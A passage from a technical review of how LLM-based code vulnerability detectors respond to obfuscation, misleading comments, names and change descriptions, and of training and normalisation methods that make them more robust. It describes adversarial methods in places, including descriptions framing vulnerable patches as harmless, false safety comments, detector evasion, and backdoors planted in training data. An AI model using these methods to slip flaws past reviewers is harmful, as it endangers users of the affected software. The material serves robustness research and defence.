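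4. Compare B with the average of W and W′, and calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole programs, since runs on the same program are related.

For a yes/no question, let q be the probability that the model answers "vulnerable" for the original program, and q′ the probability for the rewritten one. If the runs are independent, then for each program

W = 2q(1 − q)
W′ = 2q′(1 − q′)
B = q(1 − q′) + q′(1 − q)

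and therefore

B − (W + W′)/2 = (q − q′)²

The difference is zero when rewriting leaves the probability unchanged, however noisy the model is. Comparing B with W alone can miss an effect. If a model answers "vulnerable" with 50% probability on the original program and always on the rewritten one, B and W are both 50%, so the rewrite appears to have had no effect.

Suppose two runs on the same original program disagree for 10% of programs, and a run on the original disagrees with a run on the rewritten version for 18%. Reporting 18% as the effect of rewriting would be wrong, since more than half of it could be ordinary variation between runs. The 8-point difference is also uncertain. With 200 programs and one comparison of each kind per program, its 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 to 14.8 points if the comparisons are independent. With 100 programs, the interval includes zero.

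Two quite different models could produce these figures. Both give their usual answer 94.7% of the time on each original program, which makes W equal to 10%.

| What rewriting does | W | W′ | B | B minus average of W and W′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the usual answer for one program in ten | 10% | 10% | 18% | 8.0 points |
| Lowers the chance of the usual answer to 85.8% for every program | 10% | 24.4% | 18% | 0.8 points |

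In the top row, the model reliably gives a new verdict on a tenth of the programs after they are rewritten. In the bottom row, its usual verdict stays the same for every program, but it gives that verdict less reliably. A majority vote over several runs would remove most of the errors in the bottom row but hardly any in the top row. Distinguishing the two cases requires running the model repeatedly on the rewritten programs.

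Two runs on each version are enough to estimate these averages over many programs, but showing an effect on a single program takes more runs. If a model answers "vulnerable" three times for the original and "clean" three times for the rewrite, shuffling the six answers at random would split them just as completely 10% of the time. With five runs on each version, the figure is 0.8%.

### Obfuscation lowers detection and sometimes raises it

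*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 565 vulnerable files in four languages. The models were DeepSeek-V3 and R1, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, three sizes of Qwen2.5, two Llama models, and five Qwen and Llama models trained on R1's reasoning. GPT-4o obfuscated the files using 12 techniques or groups of techniques. A detection counted only if the model named the right type of vulnerability, alone or in a list.

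The next table gives the share of all comparisons in which a detection was lost or gained after obfuscation. Two of its columns, detections before obfuscation and the share of those lost, are calculated from the paper's success rates.

| Language | Files | Detected before | Lost | Gained | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 128 | 58% | 10.7% | 8.1% | 18% |
| Python | 210 | 17% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 44% |
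| C++ | 84 | 19% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 48% |
| C | 143 | 15% | 8.4% | 7.1% | 58% |

Solidity, a language for programs that run on blockchains, had the highest share of changed results, and the paper describes it as the most sensitive of the four. But the models also found far more vulnerabilities in Solidity to begin with, so they had more detections to lose. Relative to the number of initial detections, Solidity was the least affected and C the most. The same problem weakens the finding that reasoning models in the Qwen and Llama families lose more detections than their ordinary counterparts, since the reasoning models generally started with more.

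Gains nearly offset losses, as expected if much of the change were random. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0.00001 and say this effectively eliminates randomness, but Zheng and colleagues give reason to doubt that. Without repeated runs on the original programs, it is unclear how much of the 18.8% change rate for Solidity is due to obfuscation.

Some effects are too large to be noise. Virtualization replaces ordinary code with instructions for an invented machine, plus an interpreter that carries them out. It cut DeepSeek-R1's detection rate from 29% to 5% in C and from 24% to 5% in C++, but only from 78% to 74% in Solidity. Mixing in a second programming language also lowered detection substantially. The virtualization results depend on GPT-4o having written the interpreters correctly. If it accidentally removed a vulnerability, the model under test would be wrongly marked as missing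 it.

Deleting comments had the opposite effect on some models. It raised R1's detection rate in C from 29% to 35%, or about nine files. The paper suggests that obfuscation can remove misleading surface cues and direct the model to the flaw. Alternatively, strange code may make a model more likely to report something. When Li and colleagues accepted any reported vulnerability as a detection, Qwen2.5-14B's rate in C rose from 39% to 80% after renaming. Its rate for naming the right type rose from 8% to 17%. About one in five reports named the right type both before and after renaming, so renaming seems to have doubled the number of files the model flagged without making its reports more accurate. Every file in the study was vulnerable, so the results don't show whether false alarms on clean files would also have doubled.

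### Agents on the same files

Li and colleagues also tested two coding agents, GitHub Copilot running on GPT-5 and Codex running on GPT-5-Codex. An agent can call tools and use prompts written by its developer, so its results depend on those as well as on the model. In most cases the agents found more of the vulnerabilities than the 15 models did. They still missed some vulnerabilities they had detected in the original code after the researchers added inline assembly to Solidity code and virtualized C or C++ code.

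The paper is inconsistent about how stable the agents were. Its text reports very low rates of lost detections and calls the agents substantially more robust, but its summary says obfuscation affected them almost exactly as much as it did the other models.

Neither reading is safe because of how the researchers picked the files. From each language, they took the five files on which the other models had lost the most detections and the five on which those models had gained the most. Some of these extreme results were probably due to chance and wouldn't recur with a new system, so the agents would look steadier on these 40 files even if they were no steadier in general. A random sample would have avoided this bias.

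On Python, the Copilot agent with GPT-5 did slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 alone. The likely cause was GPT-5 rather than Copilot's tools, because Copilot did about as well as DeepSeek-V3 alone when it ran on DeepSeek-V3 instead. But each language contributed only ten files, and some of the differences between the two DeepSeek setups came from a single file.

### Misleading names and false fixes

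*SoK* removed information from programs, as obfuscation does, but also added false information. It tested Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and o3, together with UniXcoder, a smaller model fine-tuned on BigVul. The test functions also came from BigVul, with 100 vulnerable and 100 non-vulnerable functions in each of C and C++. Some edits renamed functions to suggest the wrong answer. Others added a safe use of a function often considered unsafe, such as `strcpy`, or a check that looked like a fix but didn't remove the flaw.

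Misleading function names and false fixes lowered the accuracy of all seven models. Misleading variable names generally had little effect. Safe use of `strcpy` and `strcat` shifted Qwen3, Claude and Gemini towards "vulnerable" and the other models towards "clean", so an average over models could have hidden both shifts.

GPT-4o lost the least accuracy, 4.4% in relative terms, followed by UniXcoder with 6.1%. Claude lost 14.9% and Gemini 19.1%, although Gemini had the highest F1 of the six language models on unchanged code. Seven models are too few to establish *SoK*'s finding that robustness has little to do with accuracy on unchanged code. The six language models also had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.66, so they differed too little in accuracy to show much about its relation to robustness. UniXcoder's F1 of 0.85 isn't comparable, because UniXcoder had trained on BigVul, where counting words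 does about as well.

The ranking also partly reflects each model's accuracy before the edits, because accuracy that starts low has less room to fall. Some edits applied only to vulnerable functions and others only to non-vulnerable ones, so accuracy on those edits depends on how readily a model flags code as vulnerable. GPT-4o's accuracy on one of these sets of functions was low before the edit, and *SoK* notes that this largely explains why its average in C++ went up.

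### Whether the stated reason survives

A model can keep its verdict but change its explanation. This may be worse for a developer than a changed verdict, because the explanation determines which line she repairs. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a C function. The function's call to `strncpy` read past the end of its source, but Claude attributed the flaw to a later `sprintf` and described the `strncpy` as good practice.

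Lu and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving ten models 114 real vulnerabilities and their patched versions, along with callers, called functions and type definitions. One prompt asked only whether the code was vulnerable, and the other also named the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 then judged whether the cause stated in each reply matched the real one. When its judgments on 400 replies were compared with those of human experts, GPT-5 was wrong for 9% of the replies it had judged a mismatch and 1.5% of those it had judged a match.

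The models gave 4,560 verdicts, of which 2,394 (52.5%) were correct. Half of the samples were vulnerable, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. Many of the correct verdicts must have been luck, so it is unsurprising that 725 of them (30.3%) came with the wrong reason. Llama 3.1-8B flagged more than 80% of the vulnerable samples but identified the real cause in fewer than 10%.

For the rewriting test, Lu and colleagues switched to 100 small artificial programs from Juliet, since real projects are hard to rewrite automatically without disturbing the flaw. They removed comments and names that revealed the answer, then applied 26 kinds of rewrite without changing the faulty lines. Each rewritten program had to compile, and two people checked that its meaning was unchanged. Five failed at first and had to be revised.

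The score is a strict F1 that counts a flagged vulnerability only if the model also gives the right cause. The table shows seven of the models and the average of all ten.

| Model | No hint, before | No hint, after | Type named, before | Type named, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 89.1 | 72.1 | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4 | 69.2 | 23.6 | 92.8 | 72.6 |
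| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1 | 22.9 | 96.0 | 80.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 68.9 | 44.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.5 | 11.9 | 67.3 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0 | 24.1 | 51.5 | 57.8 |
| Average of ten | 53.5 | 26.8 | 62.0 | 47.5 |

When the models weren't told which type of weakness to look for, rewriting the programs halved the average score. These programs are short and self-contained, so missing context can't explain the drop. Naming the type of weakness roughly halved the drop, perhaps because inserted code adds more places that look like bugs and knowing the type helps a model rule some of them out.

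Only Claude's score with the hint rose. Lu and colleagues found that it recognized the inserted changes, and they take this as a sign that it was trained against such tests. But its recall rose from 52% to 79% while its precision fell from 51% to 46%, which also fits a model that flags more code when something looks odd.

The strict score falls if either the verdict or the reason becomes wrong, so it can't show how often only the reason changed. The obfuscation study's two scoring methods come closer to separating the verdict from the reason. Obfuscation rarely reduced the share of vulnerable files in which a model reported some flaw, but it often changed whether the right type was among those reported. The verdict was more stable than the reason, partly because a model can easily keep answering "vulnerable".

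A tester can measure the consistency of explanations separately from that of verdicts by taking only the pairs in which both verdicts are "vulnerable" and counting how often the stated causes agree. Line numbers have to be translated first, since a rewrite moves the code. The judge that compares the causes should also compare pairs of runs on the unchanged program, so that the baseline includes both the model's ordinary variation and the judge's mistakes. As with verdicts, explanations can agree and still be wrong.

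### Translating obfuscated code

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, provide some evidence that stronger models' failures on rewritten code are not caused by an inability to understand what it does, though they tested translation rather than bug finding. They had seven models translate short programs from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python, then ran tests on the results. This gives a direct check of correctness that bug finding usually lacks.

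Five kinds of obfuscation, including renaming and dead code, barely affected the best two models. GPT-4.1 passed on 92.9% of the original programs and 90.0% of the obfuscated ones, and Qwen3-Coder-30B passed on 88.3% and 90.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B fell from 71.8% to 59.6%, and CodeLlama-7B from 57.1% to 48.9%. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 53.9% to 67.2%. The other two models were CodeLlama-70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2.

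The programs solve 164 exercises from HumanEval, a public benchmark, so the models may have seen the solutions in training. The input also included each exercise's original prompt, so a model might have worked partly from the task description instead of the obfuscated code. Translation is also more forgiving than bug finding, because a model that recognizes a sorting function can write a correct one in Python without noticing an off-by-one error in the original.

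### Comments and descriptions that mislead

A general language model also reads comments, commit messages and descriptions of a proposed change. Editing these doesn't change the program's behaviour, but it can change the evidence about whether the program has a bug. If a model gets only the TensorFlow function that divides by `num_splits`, a true comment saying that callers never pass zero is relevant, so the goal shouldn't be for the model to ignore every comment. A comment that contradicts the code in front of the model is a cleaner test, because the model can check it.

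*SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) keeps the code fixed and varies the description. It takes real vulnerabilities from old patches and has GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write titles and descriptions that present the vulnerable change in different ways, for example as a routine clean-up. If a reviewing agent's verdict changes by more than its ordinary variation, the description must be the cause.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, who added an author's name, a framing of the task or the result of an earlier analysis to functions from PrimeVul. The added text affected all eight models they tested. It mainly changed how often a model flagged code, and had less effect on how well the model told vulnerable code from safe code. For example, a note marking a function as safe might lower recall from 70% to 50% and the false alarm rate from 40% to 20%. The gap between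 the two would stay at 30 points, but a tester who used only vulnerable functions would conclude that the model had become worse at finding bugs.

Evidence on the effect of misleading comments is mixed. *Trusting the Tool* also cites Thornton, who found that they had no significant effect on frontier models, though with only 100 samples the benchmark could easily have missed an effect of a few points. In another study it cites, comments falsely claiming that code was safe did mislead detectors, and separating the code from unverifiable claims worked better than telling the model to distrust them. In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), removing a misleading description of a change recovered all the relevant detections it had suppressed. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) reports that an attacker can hide vulnerabilities from most of the detectors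 it tested, including ones with good recall on ordinary code.

### Whole projects and the strongest models

On a whole project, even the baseline for a rewriting test is hard to establish, because repeated scans of the same code can give different results. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran the same agent-based scan ten times on one version of Pillow, a Python library for images, using GPT-5 mini to judge suspicious places in the code. Three scans produced on average 75.8% of all the findings from the ten scans, and five produced 85.7%. When a scan missed a finding that another had reported, the model had nearly always examined the place and dismissed it as a false alarm. Of the findings that rested on several separate judgments, 73.0% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 15.8% of those that rested on one. The study didn't rewrite the project, but findings that rest on several judgments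 would be a much better starting point for a test that did.

Lu and colleagues cite work in which language models found previously unknown vulnerabilities that conventional tools had missed. A search found no studies that tested the strongest models of late 2026 on rewritten programs. The closest is an experiment in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, where one transformation roughly halved the success rate of an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and raised that of an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5. If each success rate comes from 30 trials, chance could explain the rise but not the fall.

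Most of the other results are for older models. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be considerably more consistent when code is rewritten. Success at finding bugs doesn't show that they are, because a bug hunter can run a model many times and needs only one success that she can confirm, for instance with an input that crashes the program. A model with a 30% chance of finding a flaw in each independent run will find it at least once in ten runs 97% of the time. If rewriting the code cuts that chance to 10%, ten runs will still find the flaw 65% of the time. The model would therefore do well in a search for new vulnerabilities despite doing poorly in a rewriting test. The drop matters more to a developer who relies on a single automated review of each change, because the chance that the review finds the flaw falls from 30% to 10%.

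## Training on rewritten programs and other repairs

If a detector changes its answer when someone rewrites the code, the obvious repair is data augmentation, which adds rewritten programs to the training data with the labels of the originals. A tool can produce these programs in bulk without manual labeling. The repair usually works when the test uses the same rewrite as the training. The model may have learned to rely on what the code does, or it may only have become familiar with that kind of edit. Testing with a different rewrite can show which explanation is right.

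### Training with one rewrite and testing with another

Risse and Böhme ran this test in 2023 on the six pretrained models from their patch experiment. They used Devign and the older VulDeePecker dataset. They wrote ten rewrites, plus an eleventh that picks one of the ten at random for each function. For each model and dataset, they did the following:

1. Train the model on the original functions and test it on the original test set.
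2. Apply one rewrite to the test set and test the same model again.
3. Apply that rewrite to the training set too, train a new model, and test it on the rewritten test set.
4. Test the new model on test sets changed by each of the other ten rewrites.

Repeating this for all eleven rewrites gives 110 mismatched combinations for each model and dataset. The table shows the average drop from step 1, in points of accuracy for Devign and F1 for VulDeePecker.

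| Model | Devign, test only | Devign, same rewrite | Devign, different rewrite | VulDeePecker, test only | VulDeePecker, same rewrite | VulDeePecker, different rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 4.3 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 5.4 |
| CoTexT | 2.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 9.3 | 0.6 | 9.1 |
| CodeBERT | 3.4 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 | 8.2 |
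| VulBERTa | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 7.3 |
| PLBART | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

(The paper gives 4.3 as the mean loss on VulDeePecker with ordinary training, though its own rows average 4.5.)

Training with the same rewrite as in testing restored 69.0% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66.2% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. Risse and Böhme report that training with a different rewrite made these drops larger on average, by 30.2% on Devign and 77.5% on VulDeePecker.

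The 77.5% overstates the increase in loss, because Risse and Böhme averaged the percentage increases for each model. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker more than tripled, but only from 0.6 to 2.0 points. The mean loss grew from 4.3 to 5.9 points, a little over a third, and two of the six models lost slightly less than before. On Devign, every model lost an extra 0.5 to 0.8 points.

Unlike ordinary augmentation, Risse and Böhme's algorithm replaces the original training functions with rewritten ones, so the new models never train on unchanged code. That alone could make them less accurate. Risse and Böhme also compared each model's accuracy on rewritten code with its accuracy on the original test set, and found that the individual rewrites lowered accuracy about as much as they had before. Training on one rewrite therefore seems to have left the models about as sensitive to the others as they already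 were. Keeping the originals in the training set might prevent the extra loss of accuracy, but there is no sign that it would make the models resistant to other rewrites.

More variety in the training data helped. When Risse and Böhme trained models on a random mixture of nine rewrites and tested them on the tenth, the models recovered part of the lost accuracy, though less than when they were trained and tested on the same rewrite. Some of this recovery may come from familiarity, since several of the ten rewrites are similar. For example, two of them add comments, so a model tested on one had usually trained on the other.

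Augmentation didn't make the detectors better at finding bugs either. Even when the training rewrites matched the test rewrites, no model's average score on the rewritten test sets was higher than its score on the original code.

#### Which rewrites did the most harm

Adding whitespace, removing comments, and renaming the function or its parameters each lowered the models' accuracy by about one point or less. Reordering the function's parameters lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the model. Adding an empty function and a call to it lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 18.1 points, and pasting code from the training set into a comment lowered it by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

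The comment result is the clearest failure, since a comment has no effect on the program and the pasted code may come from a function with the opposite label. Reordering parameters is a less clean test because it preserves the program's behaviour only if every call to the function is changed too.

The small effect of renaming does not contradict ALERT's results, because Risse and Böhme chose new names at random, whereas ALERT searched for names that misled the model. The names ALERT found overturned 54% of CodeBERT's correct predictions on Devign. Random renaming produces few such names, so it gives a model few examples from which to learn to resist a search like ALERT's.

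### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts the search inside the training process. For each program, it looks for the rewrite on which the current model does worst and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on that version. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, state the goal as

minimise over w: E[ max L(w, q(x), y) ], where the maximum is over all q in Qᵏ

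Here w stands for the weights, x is a program with correct answer y, L is the loss, and Qᵏ is the set of all sequences of k rewrites. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(w, x, y) instead.

Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation. The paper's eight rewrites give eight sequences of length one and 32,768 of length five, not counting the choices of new names and inserted text. To reduce the computation, Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied the rewrites before training with the names left blank, as in `if (•₁ > 0) •₂ = false`, so during training they only had to fill the blanks, using a gradient step much like DAMP's. They also trained only against single rewrites.

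Filling the blanks by gradient matters a great deal. Code2seq had an F1 of 41.4% for method names on one set of Java projects. Inserting a print statement lowered this by 3.8 points with random text and by 10.2 points with text chosen by gradient. For wrapping code in a `try` block, the losses were 1.4 and 7.8 points. (Neither edit is strictly equivalent, but a method's name should survive both.)

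Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that models trained against single rewrites also withstood longer sequences of rewrites. This is useful because training against the sequences themselves would take far more computation. However, the sequences combine the same eight rewrites, so the result doesn't show that the models can withstand other rewrites. The task was predicting names, so the result doesn't show better bug detection either.

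Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on programs whose variables ALERT had renamed. Accuracy on ALERT's examples rose by 87.59% for CodeBERT and 92.32% for GraphCodeBERT. These figures are hard to interpret because the examples were selected for making the original models fail. A stricter test would search for new renamings that make the fine-tuned models fail.

Earlier researchers trained models on rewritten programs and tested them on rewrites other than those used in training. Risse and Böhme note that one team trained on names chosen using gradients and tested on random ones, while Yang and colleagues trained on names chosen by ALERT and tested on names chosen by MHM. The training helped in both cases, but the rewrites used for training and testing only renamed identifiers.

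Searching for each example also takes far more computation than applying a random rewrite. ALERT needed about 1,080 model runs per program on CodeBERT's vulnerability detector. At that rate, searching Devign's 21,000 training functions once would take about 23 million runs, and the results would start to become outdated as soon as training changed the weights.

### Pulling equivalent programs together

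Augmentation and adversarial training teach a model to give the right label to each version of a program separately. Contrastive training instead pushes the model's internal vectors for equivalent programs together and those for different programs apart. It needs no labels for the final task.

In *Contrastive Code Representation Learning* (2020), Jain, Jain and colleagues used a compiler to produce equivalent versions of JavaScript programs and trained a network to pick them out from many unrelated programs. On a clone-detection test with altered code, the network beat RoBERTa, a standard language model of the time, by 39% on a measure of how well a model ranks true pairs above false ones. It also beat competing models by 2 to 13 percentage points at summarising ordinary code and predicting TypeScript types.

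He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations*, provide the most detailed recent measurements. They continued the training of four existing models of about 125 million parameters on Java and Python code with six rewrites: renaming variables, exchanging loops in each direction, two changes to how code increments a variable, and swapping the branches of an `if`. For program i, the contrastive part of their loss is

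ℓᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) ]

where zᵢ is the program's vector, scaled to length 1, P(i) is the set of its equivalents in the current batch, p runs over that set, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. Suppose a batch holds one equivalent program and one unrelated one. If the similarity zᵢ·zⱼ is 0.7 for both, the fraction is one half and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the similarities to 0.9 and 0.5, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02.

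He and colleagues tested the models on finding other solutions to the same programming problem, and on classifying programs by the problem they solve. They rewrote each test program using all of the six rewrites that applied to it. Contrastive training raised the score on rewritten programs by a median of 8.07 points on the first task and 3.56 on the second. It recovered a median of 29.6% of the points lost to rewriting on the first task, but only 8.7% on the second. The extra training took about 80 hours of computing on H100 graphics processors per model, which is a small amount by the standards of 2026.

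Some of the gain came from training on more rewritten code. When He and colleagues removed the contrastive loss but kept the rewritten programs, CodeBERT still got between a quarter and three quarters of its improvement, depending on the dataset.

#### The same models on different rewrites

He and colleagues point out that they tested on the same six rewrites they used in training, although in new combinations. Their results also include a test of contrastive training on mostly unfamiliar rewrites. *ContraBERT* (2023) had already applied contrastive training to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, using edits that included renaming, reordering statements and inserting dead code. Those edits included only one of the six rewrites in the 2026 test, variable renaming. The table shows scores for finding solutions to the same problem, before and after rewriting.

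| Model | Java250 | Python800 | C++1400 | POJ104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 77.3 → 51.2 | 83.7 → 62.2 | 56.2 → 25.6 | 85.5 → 56.0 |
| CodeBERT with ContraBERT's training | 82.2 → 49.6 | 85.6 → 63.4 | 57.7 → 27.1 | 89.6 → 62.8 |
| CodeBERT with He and colleagues' training | 82.4 → 59.3 | 85.6 → 70.6 | 57.8 → 31.4 | 88.8 → 62.0 |

ContraBERT's training improved CodeBERT on the original programs but hardly reduced the damage from these rewrites, and on Java250 the drop grew from 26 to 33 points. The version based on GraphCodeBERT lost 1.0 to 1.5 points more than plain GraphCodeBERT on three datasets and about the same number on Python800. ContraBERT handles familiar rewrites much better. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) found that renaming and reordering misled ContraBERT models far less often than other models in identifying a program's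 author. So contrastive training seems to have the same limitation that Risse and Böhme found in augmentation.

Results on vulnerability detection also depend on which rewrites are used. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* reports that UniXcoder's performance fell by only 0.1% on average under four rewrites of conditions and loops, and attributes this to contrastive training. Yet in Risse and Böhme's experiment, where the rewrites mostly inserted, renamed or reordered parts of the code, UniXcoder lost more accuracy on Devign than any other model tested.

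He and colleagues left out Devign because its labels are unreliable, so their study doesn't show whether the repair helps to find bugs. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that contrastively trained detectors still often miss the vulnerable pattern. One likely reason is the choice of programs that training pushes apart. If they are all unrelated, the contrastive loss doesn't teach the detector to separate a vulnerable function from its patched version, which may differ by a single character. Pushing these two versions apart as well would address this, but it requires reliable pairs.

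### Keeping only the relevant code

An edit cannot affect a model's prediction if it does not change the model's input. Bielik and Vechev used this idea in 2020 to predict types in JavaScript and TypeScript. They also used adversarial training and allowed the model to abstain.

One method first trains a model that also scores its own certainty and gives no answer when the score is below a threshold. The method then represents the program as a graph and removes as many edges as it can while keeping the loss about the same. For example, to predict what `parseInt(hex.substring(1), radix)` returns, the model may need only the fact that the code calls something named `parseInt` with two arguments. Renaming `hex` then has no effect, because the name no longer reaches the part of the network that makes the prediction. The rule for removing an edge uses only the kind of edge and the kinds of node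 it joins, so a misleading name can't affect which edges remain.

The method then trains a model adversarially on the reduced graph. This model predicts types only for the easy cases, so the method writes those types into the program and trains another model on the remaining cases. It repeats this until a new model adds no predictions.

Bielik and Vechev call a prediction robust if the model answers correctly or abstains in every round of an attack of up to 1,300 rounds. The table gives the results for GGNN and for GNT, a graph version of the Transformer.

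| Training | GGNN accuracy | GGNN robustness | GNT accuracy | GNT robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 52.1% | 89.3% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial only | 86.1% | 57.9% | 88.3% | 50.0% |
| Full method, always answering | 87.7% | 67.0% | 86.6% | 62.3% |
| Full method, abstaining on about 70% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

A model that always answers can be robust only where its original answer is correct. On that basis, the attack could overturn about 40% of GGNN's correct answers after ordinary training and 24% after the full method. This is an improvement, though a stronger attack might overturn more.

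The figures in the bottom row are easy to misread, because a model that never answered would be 100% robust. GNT answered correctly for 29.3% of the samples, and 90% of those answers, or about 26% of all samples, stayed correct under every modification tried. For a tool that suggests types, reliable answers to a quarter of the questions may be more useful than unreliable answers to all of them.

The attacks used the same kinds of modification as the training. Bielik and Vechev trace the few remaining errors of the abstaining models to code structures that neither the training programs nor the modifications covered. They also didn't test the method on bug detection, where reducing the input is harder. The overflow in `greet` depends on two array sizes, a read, a copy and the lack of a check between them. Removing any of these details from the input could hide the flaw or make safe code look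 unsafe.

#### Slices for language models

*LLMxCPG* (2025) applies a similar idea to vulnerabilities. It turns the code into a graph that combines syntax with control flow and data dependencies. A fine-tuned language model with 32 billion parameters writes a query for this graph, and an analysis tool runs the query and returns a slice of the code, made up of the statements along the suspicious path. Another fine-tuned model of the same size classifies the slice as vulnerable or safe. On three collections of real code, slicing removed 68% to 91% of the text.

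A good slice leaves out unused functions and pasted comments, which were among the most harmful edits in Risse and Böhme's experiment. But the model that writes the query still takes the code as input, so a rewrite can mislead it before slicing begins. Security experts examined 25 of the system's wrong answers and found that 40% of the queries targeted the wrong type of weakness and another 32% missed important context.

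On SVEN, a dataset absent from its training, *LLMxCPG* reached 60.2% accuracy, while four older detectors scored between 33% and 51%. Its F1 of 70.5% is only 3.8 points above what flagging every function would score. It found 95% of the vulnerable functions, but its precision of 56% implies that it also flagged about three quarters of the safe ones. On a small test from PrimeVul, which was part of its training data, it flagged 18 of 40 vulnerable functions and none of the 40 patched ones, so it can distinguish some flaws from their patches. The older detectors were much smaller models, so comparing *LLMxCPG* with them doesn't show how much of its gain comes from slicing.

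A more structured representation of the program has helped by itself. When programs were rewritten, GGNN, whose graph includes data flow, got far fewer of its previously correct method names wrong than code2vec did, although rewrites that added nodes to the graph still affected it.

### Putting code into a standard form

Most of the repairs so far require access to the model's weights, which users of a commercial language model don't have. They can still change the input. Suppose a tool N converts every program to a standard form before the model receives it. If N gives the same result for a program p and its rewritten version T(p), then

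f(N(T(p))) = f(N(p))

holds for any deterministic model f, however fragile. No amount of retraining gives such a guarantee. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (2020) proposes this repair for identifying authors, and Risse and Böhme acknowledge that standard names would neutralise some of their rewrites.

But the guarantee covers only the rewrites that N undoes. No tool can undo every rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour, because it would have to recognise every pair of equivalent programs. A standard form can even make a rewrite that N doesn't undo change more of the text. Suppose N renames variables in order of appearance. The line `lo = 0; hi = len;` becomes `v1 = 0; v2 = v3;`. Swapping the two statements before renaming gives `v1 = v2; v3 = 0;`, so `len` changes from `v3` to `v2`, and every later use of these variables changes too. A better tool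 would put independent statements in a fixed order before renaming variables.

Language models can also act as N, without hand-written rules. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tested ten of them, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, as a defence against backdoors. A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that code containing it later gets the answer the attacker wants. The language models removed inserted patterns such as dead code almost completely, but disrupted patterns made of equivalent rewrites only about half the time. This defence has an additional risk in bug detection, because a language model that tidies code may change `>` to `>=` and repair the bug before the detector gets the program, or introduce a bug that wasn't there.

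Another repair that doesn't change the weights is to run the model on several variants of a program and combine its predictions. This multiplies the computation by the number of variants, and majority voting made both of Hort and colleagues' detectors less accurate.

### What stability costs in accuracy

In Bielik and Vechev's experiments, adversarial training alone lowered the accuracy of all five models they tested by 0.6 to 1.3 points and raised robustness by 0.2 to 7 points. But this trade-off isn't inevitable. Bielik and Vechev's full method made GGNN both more accurate and more robust, and He and colleagues' contrastive training raised GraphCodeBERT's score on the original POJ104 programs by 6.6 points.

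Making a model more stable reduces its accuracy if the model stops using information that its task requires. A model that identifies which problem a program solves can ignore loop keywords without losing accuracy, because they provide little information about the problem. But a bug detector that ignores names cannot detect that the arguments in `setTimeout(delay, fn)` are in the wrong order.

If buffer sizes happen to predict the labels in a dataset, a detector that stops using this spurious feature will score lower on that dataset's test set, even if it does better on new code. A small loss of benchmark accuracy may therefore mean that a repair has worked. To check whether it has, a tester needs data in which the spurious feature doesn't predict the label, such as another project's code or pairs of vulnerable and patched functions.

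Testing a detector on patched functions also shows whether a repair to the detector has made it insensitive to all code changes. The reasoning models that Huang and colleagues trained would pass a test that used only equivalent rewrites, but they barely distinguished vulnerable functions from patched ones.
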